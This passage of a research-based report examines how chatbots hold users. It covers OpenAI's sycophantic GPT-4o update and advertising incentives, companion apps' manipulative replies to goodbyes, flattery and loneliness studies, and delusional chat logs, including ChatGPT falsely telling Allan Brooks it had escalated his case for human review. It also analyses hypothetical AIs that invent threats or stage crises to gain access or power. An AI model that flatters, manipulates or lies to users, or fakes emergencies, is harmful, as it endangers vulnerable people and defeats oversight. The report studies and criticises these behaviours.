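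A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. This warning is more specific than the one in OpenAI's account. The reporters also describe the cause with more certainty than OpenAI does. They say the company found it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

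The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and he was including those from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is an inference that sycophancy caused these crises, and a further inference that the pursuit of return visits did. The April update can't explain all of them, since it lasted only a few days and Altman had been receiving strange emails from users since March. Some of the people may have become ill anyway, and a count of known cases doesn't provide a rate for comparison. The interviews do support the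 claim that people inside OpenAI had seen the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, said the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### What OpenAI now optimises for

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

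Altman then declared a "code red" in a December memo that called for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Relying on one-click feedback had greatly increased the number of daily users in the GPT-4o period. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump" (quoted in a reprint at Magzter).

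Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. That goes beyond Altman's quoted words, because user signals also include complaints about wrong answers. But Altman also wanted to top LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. In the data from that site that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by a wide margin.

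OpenAI publicly distinguishes between time spent and return visits. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says more bluntly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

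The distinction makes some sense. In Kleinberg's model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are a better guide to benefit than session length. But this holds only if the reflective self knows what it is getting. A user who returns because ChatGPT has convinced him that his business plan is brilliant is making a considered decision based on bad information. Nor would a promise about time spent have stopped HH, if staff are right that it won the A/B test on return visits.

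The rest of the record since then is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model in May avoided unnecessary follow-up questions, which a company trying to maximise engagement might have kept. The model also drew more on past chats, files and, if connected, Gmail. Personal context can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI may have trained its new model to resist this, and it lets users see some of the remembered material, delete it or use a temporary chat.

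OpenAI was late in testing for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such tests can miss harmful behaviour that their questions don't cover, though. Williams's chatbots passed two public sycophancy tests even though they encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026 for adults on its free and cheapest plans. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned over it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she had deep reservations about the company's strategy, though she didn't object to advertising itself. Gizmodo quoted her view that OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

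OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label them and keep them separate from the answers, and that they would not appear near topics such as mental health or politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system writes the reply and another chooses the advertisement. This makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a recommendation, but it doesn't affect OpenAI's interest in how often people come back.

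That interest predates advertising. The GPT-4o update came nine months before OpenAI announced plans for advertisements, when the company already wanted more users and subscribers. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money immediately from each additional visit by a free user, whereas before, such visits mostly cost it money.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue is still small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, with more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT each week, or about a dollar per user per year. But the company has told investors to expect $100 billion by 2030, according to a source cited by Axios (2026). Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT, that would require about twelve times as much revenue per user as now. OpenAI could get there by charging more per advertisement, showing more of them or increasing use. It had more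 than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

The way advertisers pay affects which conversations are most valuable to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* offers billing by views or by clicks. Billing by views rewards showing more ads. Most campaigns now pay by click or aim for an outcome such as a sale, which makes a short conversation about a new kitchen worth more than a long one about loneliness. These campaigns give OpenAI more reason to steer people towards shopping than to keep them chatting, although users who trust ChatGPT like a friend may also be more likely to use it for shopping.

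OpenAI reports that its own measures of trust and user experience have "remained strong" during the rollout, but gives no figures. Outsiders could send the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements and compare how often the replies flatter the user or invite another message. This comparison would miss the most likely effect, which is that revenue from return visits influences which version of a model OpenAI releases. Subscribers who never see an advertisement would get that version too.

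## How chatbots keep people talking, and what it does to them

Companies that make companion chatbots want users to return, much as OpenAI does. Unlike people using a news feed, their users sometimes say goodbye before leaving, which gives the chatbot one more chance to reply while they are still there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

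### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The paper calls the exchanges "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

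| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
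| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, for an average of 37%. This excludes the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness chatbot run by a public benefit corporation, which never gave such a reply. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* gives 43% instead of 37%, based on an earlier version of the paper.

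The audit can't show whether companies train chatbots to give these replies, write them into the chatbot's instructions or get them as a side effect, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, although its maker had openly trained its chatbot for engagement, so that kind of training doesn't inevitably produce pleading. Some of the replies may come from the way users write characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A character written as a jealous vampire may grab a user's arm because users want that kind of story.

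### Why people stay after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on American adults. They report a total of 3,300, but the samples they list add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes, and they didn't know they would be paid for the extra time.

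The table shows what they did. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read one such exchange on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
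| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is based on the number of messages people sent after a chatbot hinted at "one more thing", and it is so large partly because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest held them for an extra 82 seconds.

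Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when they read the reply. The researchers looked for feelings that a reply had changed and that were associated with staying longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

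This analysis is only suggestive, because people who feel curious may differ in other ways from people who don't. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence. After a 15-minute chat, the "one more thing" message raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The message worked just as well after a five-minute chat. In Kleinberg's terms, it made the conversation more moreish but no more valuable.

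Many people also kept talking out of politeness. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people responded politely or apologetically in 43% and repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters. After the chatbot "grabbed" one participant's arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

Three of the five tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. The more manipulative people found a reply, the more they wanted to leave, so a clingy chatbot may prolong a conversation but lose the user later. The "one more thing" message didn't make people more inclined to leave. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting it, but participants in his study did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all five replies for several months might therefore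 drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the "one more thing" message. But participants were judging a hypothetical app from a single exchange, and they may behave differently with one they use every day.

Guilt may matter more in a long relationship than it did with Jessie. About half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to an earlier study by De Freitas reported in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). There is little evidence on how such tactics work over months. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. When Day kept asking people to say more about their feelings, some felt "pushed". After the researchers revealed its strategies, some participants felt more in control and others felt disenchanted.

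### Flattery after a quarrel

A chatbot can also keep people talking by taking their side. Researchers disagree about what in training causes this sycophancy, but in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its effects on users. They first tested how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was considering.

| Type of prompt | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
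|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | Not given | 47% |

The researchers summarise this as the models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit's voters had condemned the writer. A random sample of quarrels would produce a smaller gap. The models also included GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, so current rates may differ.

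Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

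| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute. After flattery, 50% of participants did so, compared with 75% after criticism.

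These experiments compared a chatbot that backed the user with one that said the user was wrong. They had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Another problem with the third experiment is that nobody knows who was at fault. If a woman's brother crashed her car and lied about it, for example, a chatbot that told her she was wrong gave the worse advice, and her refusal to apologise did no harm. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because participants played someone Reddit voters had already judged to be in the wrong.

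The flattering replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. Participants still often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, flattery influenced people more when they thought its source was objective.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. This casts doubt on how much the reminders in New York's and California's companion laws can achieve. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot.

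### Why flattery pays better than clinging

People in the experiments rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Selecting for return visits would therefore favour flattery, just as selecting for ratings does. Longer tests might lead a company to drop clingy farewells, but they would not give it the same reason to drop flattery.

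Much of the harm falls on someone the company never observes. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister, she goes without the apology, though she may never have used the chatbot. He is unlikely to complain either, because he now believes he was right.

The backlash against GPT-4o gave companies reason to avoid flattery that people notice. Flattery that sounds like a fair assessment is probably more profitable. The evidence for this is still indirect, because Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to return after one reply or one conversation, but didn't track whether they did.

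### Short-term relief from loneliness

People return to AI companions partly because they benefit from them. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by De Freitas and others in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness over a day and over a week. In the week-long study, participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day. The researchers attribute the relief to feeling heard.

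A week is too short to show whether people begin to neglect their friends. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel better each time and also stop going to choir practice. An experiment that measured his mood after each conversation would record the relief, but losing the choir might take months to affect him. Longer studies have another problem, because an association between loneliness and chatbot use could arise because lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both.

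### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known longer experiment, a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants finished the month very slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

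The most widely reported finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and in the data he would look just like someone whom ChatGPT had made lonely. Few participants were heavy users in the ordinary sense, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team's preregistered research questions were about voice and topic, not the amount of use.

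The trial is more informative about those two choices. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, users of either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, although the advantage faded with heavier use. A more human manner can apparently increase engagement without doing more harm. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

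These comparisons adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, which can bring back the differences between people that random assignment removed. The voices made people talk for longer, so someone who typed for ten minutes a day may have been keener on ChatGPT to begin with than someone who spoke for ten minutes. The researchers also asked everyone to use ChatGPT daily, so the trial provides no direct evidence on whether lonely people seek out chatbots.

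### People who choose companions

Surveys of existing users are better suited to that question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 12% of them, but 51% described their relationship with its chatbots using words such as "friend" or "partner". People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided in the chatbots more.

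People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, a gap about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot, but only when the researchers classified users by their stated main reason for using the app. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey measures, so time spent is again a poor indicator of harm.

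These results suggest that isolated people seek out chatbots for company. They can't show that chatbots make people lonelier or lower their well-being, because the researchers surveyed each person only once. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably report low well-being whatever the chatbot did. Stanford (2026) nevertheless described the study as finding that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

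The survey by Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use looked no better among isolated people than among sociable ones, which counts against the hope that chatbots make up for missing friends. But *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of companion users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. It also identified a group of "Fulfilled Dependent Users" who scored high on problematic use, so dependence and dissatisfaction evidently don't always go together.

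### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence of whether heavy chatbot use comes before reliance on chatbots for companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to rely on them for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had relied on them for companionship at the start. Some people may therefore start using chatbots for entertainment and later come to rely on them for companionship.

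Chatbot use at the start had no direct association with well-being a year later, but it had an indirect one through how people were using chatbots by then. People who used them more intensively spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations, 0.17 and 0.14, gives about 0.02. Through this pathway, someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

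Chatbots may not be the cause of even that small figure. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. Someone who has just moved to a new city may see fewer people, talk more to Character.AI and feel less happy, all because of the move. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure. They tested whether chatbot use predicts later well-being, but not whether unhappiness predicts later chatbot use.

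*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, published in *Psychological Science*, which looked at both possibilities among adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people appeared more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so appeared to make them lonelier over time. If both are true, each would reinforce the other, and a small effect could grow over several years. But the researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots in this study either, so an event such as losing a job could have both isolated someone and led them to use a chatbot.

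Researchers could run a stronger test, modelled on the Facebook experiments, by paying a random half of regular users to give up their companions for several months. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. People who had just lost a companion might feel worse for weeks, so researchers who measured the result too early could mistake that grief for proof that the companion had been good for them.

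## Could an AI invent threats or entertainment to hold people?

A companion app that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" is already making something up to keep its user there, though only something small. A more capable system might invent something larger. It could tell a man that somebody is watching him, or write a serial so well fitted to a woman's tastes that she never wants to stop. The argument that an AI would do this has six premises:

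1. The system gains from human attention.
2. Danger and novelty hold attention.
3. The system can make content as well as select it.
4. It can fit what it makes to one person.
5. Inventing something is cheaper than finding something true.
6. Nothing stops it.

If all six premises were true, a system that kept getting better at holding attention would eventually start inventing threats and amusements. There appears to be no published case of a deployed system learning to do this as a strategy, so the argument has to rest mostly on the premises.

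### Whether invention pays

The first premise is true of most feeds, and of chatbots whose makers select for return visits. But attention can also cost a chatbot's maker money, because a subscriber who talks to it all day pays the same fixed monthly fee as one who asks it for a recipe, and uses far more computing power.

Danger and novelty attract people. Twitter's ranking promoted angry political posts that readers said they didn't want, and the "one more thing" message worked by making people curious. Danger is probably less dependable than novelty, because a person who believes in a threat may leave the conversation to call the police. A threat keeps someone talking only if they think the conversation will help them deal with it.

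The third premise is no longer in doubt, since chatbots write everything they show and some video feeds consist entirely of AI-generated clips. The fourth fits chatbots better than feeds. A chatbot adapts to whatever the user types, and those in Williams's experiments learned to identify gullible users from hints. On the AI-generated video feeds so far, users ask for the clips and the software mostly selects which ones to show.

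The fifth premise is weaker than it looks. A language model can describe an imaginary satellite as quickly as a real one, and checking facts takes extra work. But keeping an invention consistent also takes work, because the answer to each new question has to fit the earlier ones. True material is also plentiful. There are enough real disasters to fill a news feed, and TikTok's users make its videos. Generated video, by contrast, has been expensive. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's video app Sora cost about $1 million a day and fell to around 500,000 users. That is about $2 per user per day, at a time when ChatGPT's advertising brought in about $1 per user per year. Generation will get cheaper, so cost may not be much of a barrier for long.

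As stated, the sixth premise is false. Developers train their models to be at least somewhat honest, the EU bans some manipulation, and users can check what they hear. How well these safeguards work depends on what the invention is for, and there are three quite different possibilities:

- **A private drama.** A commercial product keeps one user inside an invented story because the story brings the user back.
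- **A staged crisis.** An AI fakes an emergency so that people will trust it or give it power.
- **An amused humanity.** A powerful AI keeps everyone entertained, either because that is its goal or because entertained people don't interfere.

Only private dramas have been seen among real users, and even there it is unclear whether the chatbot was trying to hold anyone.

### What 19 delusional chat logs show

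*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users. The users or their families had reported psychological harm, many through a support group, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. Most of the conversations in which they could identify the model were with GPT-4o.

The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain and used a language model to apply them to every message. To see which codes were associated with longer conversations, they counted how many messages followed each message. They compared these counts for messages with and without each code, adjusting for how far through the conversation each message came.

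The table shows three of the codes as applied to chatbots' messages. For the last column, human raters checked 20 messages per code.

| The chatbot's message | Average share of its messages | Rest of the conversation | Labels that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 9% | More than twice as long | 11 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | Probably over 50% longer | 13 of 14 |
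| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | Longer | 4 of 13 |

For claims of sentience, the paper says "more than 50% as long" but presumably means more than 50% longer, because it lists these claims among the seven codes that best predicted long conversations. Grand significance is also among the seven. In a typical message of this kind, a chatbot told a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." But raters rejected most of the language model's labels for this code and often disagreed with one another, so the finding about grand significance is the least reliable of the three.

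All of these are correlations. A man who has fallen in love with a chatbot will write to it for longer and also get more declarations of love in return. Long conversations may also cause the claims, if a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The analysis also didn't adjust for differences between users. One user's median conversation was 196 messages long and another's was 6. If the first user talked about romance and the second about tax, romantic messages would predict long conversations even if they had never persuaded anyone to stay.

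None of the 28 codes covers warnings of danger, so the study can't show whether threats hold people. Threats seem to have been less common than grandeur. Three of the 19 logs involved a feeling of being watched, compared with nine that involved pseudoscientific theories and nine that involved AI sentience. The closest example of an invented threat came when a user showed a chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A threat like this can both prolong the story and protect it, because any further contrary evidence looks like part of the suppression.

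*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to study who was driving the delusions. The researchers estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional, and how quickly that effect faded.

| Influence | Turns until it halves | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
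| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

Users pushed the chatbot strongly, but the effect wore off almost at once. The delusions kept going mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with what it had already written. This looks more like an improvising actor who won't drop a story once it has started than like a plan to hold the user, or even simple flattery. Some of the conversations began as fiction or role-play.

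This evidence also has limits. Delusional messages in a conversation about a time machine will cluster whatever causes them, and the model could wrongly count this clustering as influence. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment would resolve this, but that inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks is a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o, he spent 21 days talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him he had discovered a kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). Fortune (2025) puts the exchange at more than a million words and 300 hours, which would be about 14 hours a day.

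Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands, that he had found critical vulnerabilities in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the National Security Agency.

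An emergency that only he could fix gave him a strong reason to keep talking to ChatGPT. A system built to prolong conversations might well produce such an emergency, but that does not establish that ChatGPT invented this one to hold him.

But agreement alone could have produced the same story. If Brooks's mathematics was new and correct, it might break the encryption that protects the internet. If it could, he had found a vulnerability, and a responsible person would report it. A chatbot that accepted the mathematics and stayed consistent could end up describing a global emergency without any tendency to prolong conversations. The advice to contact the National Security Agency also counts against a strategy of keeping him talking, since an expert there might have told him it was all nonsense.

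The end of the episode also fits the explanation that ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks. When Brooks realized what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had done what he asked and escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this.

On balance, runaway agreement is the better explanation. Warnings that clustered when Brooks was about to log off, as the companion apps' pleas do, would be evidence that the chatbot had instead learned that emergencies keep people talking. The retraining test for the pleading chatbot would also help distinguish the two explanations. The remedy depends on the cause. A chatbot that agrees too readily needs training to disagree and to recover after endorsing something false. If it had learned to use emergencies to keep people talking, its developer would have to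 change what the training rewards.

A company could also favour such stories unintentionally, because in a record of return visits Brooks would have looked like a delighted customer. The safeguards did little to help him. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about psychological harm, the first personal reply he received was about how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

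### Video feeds made by AI

AI-generated entertainment has been tried on the public on a larger scale than AI-invented threats. In September 2025, Meta added Vibes, a feed of entirely AI-generated videos, to its Meta AI app. The app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'* (Perez, 2025). OpenAI released its Sora app at about the same time. Sora topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026).

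OpenAI's notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the app's closing date as 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch. The closure doesn't clearly show whether people want generated video, because The Decoder's account also mentions copyright problems, worry inside OpenAI that low-quality engagement videos would damage the brand, and a decision to use scarce computing power for coding and business products. The loss of about half the app's users is better evidence that the novelty wore off.

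Vibes lasted longer, but its success is hard to judge. Meta cited "strong early traction" when it began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* notes that the company gave no exact usage figures. Similarweb's numbers cover the whole Meta AI app in the weeks around the launch, when curiosity was probably highest. Meta has kept trying other forms. Bonk (2026) reports in *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available* that Meta's Pocket app, for making and sharing AI-generated minigames, reached the United States in August.

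Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* suggests that Sora's fans spent most of their time on it making videos and were less drawn to the feed. If that's right, Sora's decline is little evidence about the usual worry over invented entertainment, which involves a passive viewer and a system that generates a clip, measures the response and adjusts the next one for that viewer alone. A fair trial would give one group such a feed and another group ordinary human-made videos, and follow both until the novelty had worn off.

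### An AI that stages a crisis

An AI that faked an emergency to gain power would use people's attention only as a means to that end. For example, an AI that manages a hospital's computers could report a nonexistent attack and ask for wider access to stop it. People have done similar things. In August 1939, SS men staged an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and the Nazi government used such incidents to justify invading Poland. No AI is known to have staged such a crisis outside a test.

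It can be easy to get people to believe that something happened. In a 2016 survey by Chapman University, about a third of Americans agreed that their government was concealing what it knew about "the North Dakota crash", which the researchers had made up. But people risk nothing by agreeing with a survey question. Before a hospital hands over its systems because of a supposed threat, somebody will probably check the logs for evidence of it.

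This makes a staged crisis much harder to carry out than a private drama. The AI would have to deceive many people who can compare notes, and fake evidence from sources that ought to be independent. This deception gets easier as AI systems take over the sensors, the logs and the job of interpreting them, so a good defence is to keep some instruments that the AI can't alter. Exaggerating a real threat would be easier than inventing one, and the exaggeration would be harder to disprove.

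The evidence from delusional conversations is barely relevant here. ChatGPT gained no power from Brooks's belief in an emergency, and a wish for engagement doesn't give an AI a motive to seek power. Someone who fears a staged crisis needs a separate argument that an AI would have that motive, and the six premises don't contain one.

### An AI that keeps humanity amused

The best-known story about a powerful AI that entertains everybody is *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. A company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and instructs it to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI needs people's consent to upload their minds into the game, but it is extremely good at persuading them. Each person who is uploaded gets a world and a circle of friends made to suit them, and most of them are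 happy there.

CelestAI amuses people because its makers gave it that goal, so the story doesn't show that an AI with some other goal would do the same. Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, arguing that language models work nothing like CelestAI and learn human values from text. The story holds up better as a warning about instructions. A system told to maximise satisfaction, or time spent, might succeed in a way its makers would have rejected had they thought of it.

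An AI might also amuse people to stop them from interfering with its other plans. It would have to be capable enough to entertain almost everyone but weak enough that their interference could still stop it. That combination may never occur, or may not last long. All of this is speculation, and no experiment on feeds or chatbots comes close to testing it.

### Four objections

Sceptics have several replies to the argument, and each of them works against some of the scenarios and misses others.

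| Objection | Private drama | Staged crisis | Amused humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI may have no use for attention | Misses: the company wants it | Partly works: the AI needs people's trust only until it has power | Works, unless amusing people is the AI's goal |
| People find out lies | Weak: nobody else sees the conversation | Strong, while people have their own instruments | Misses, if the AI is open about the entertainment |
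| Rivals expose the lies | Works, if the user consults one | Works, if rivals have independent information | Misses, if one AI has no rivals |
| Manipulated users leave | Partly works | Misses: people can't leave an emergency | Weak, if there is nowhere better to go |

Brooks's case supports the objection about rivals. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to New York Times reporting cited by Fortune. But this took about three weeks, and he had to think of asking it. A second chatbot may also have only the text the user pastes in, and if its developer has trained it on approval too, it may respond the same way as the first.

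The farewell experiments partly support the objection that users leave, but the flattery experiments are evidence against it. One of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day. The researchers chose people who had got into trouble, so the study can't show how often users stay, but it does show that some stay for a very long time.

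### Inventions that people might want

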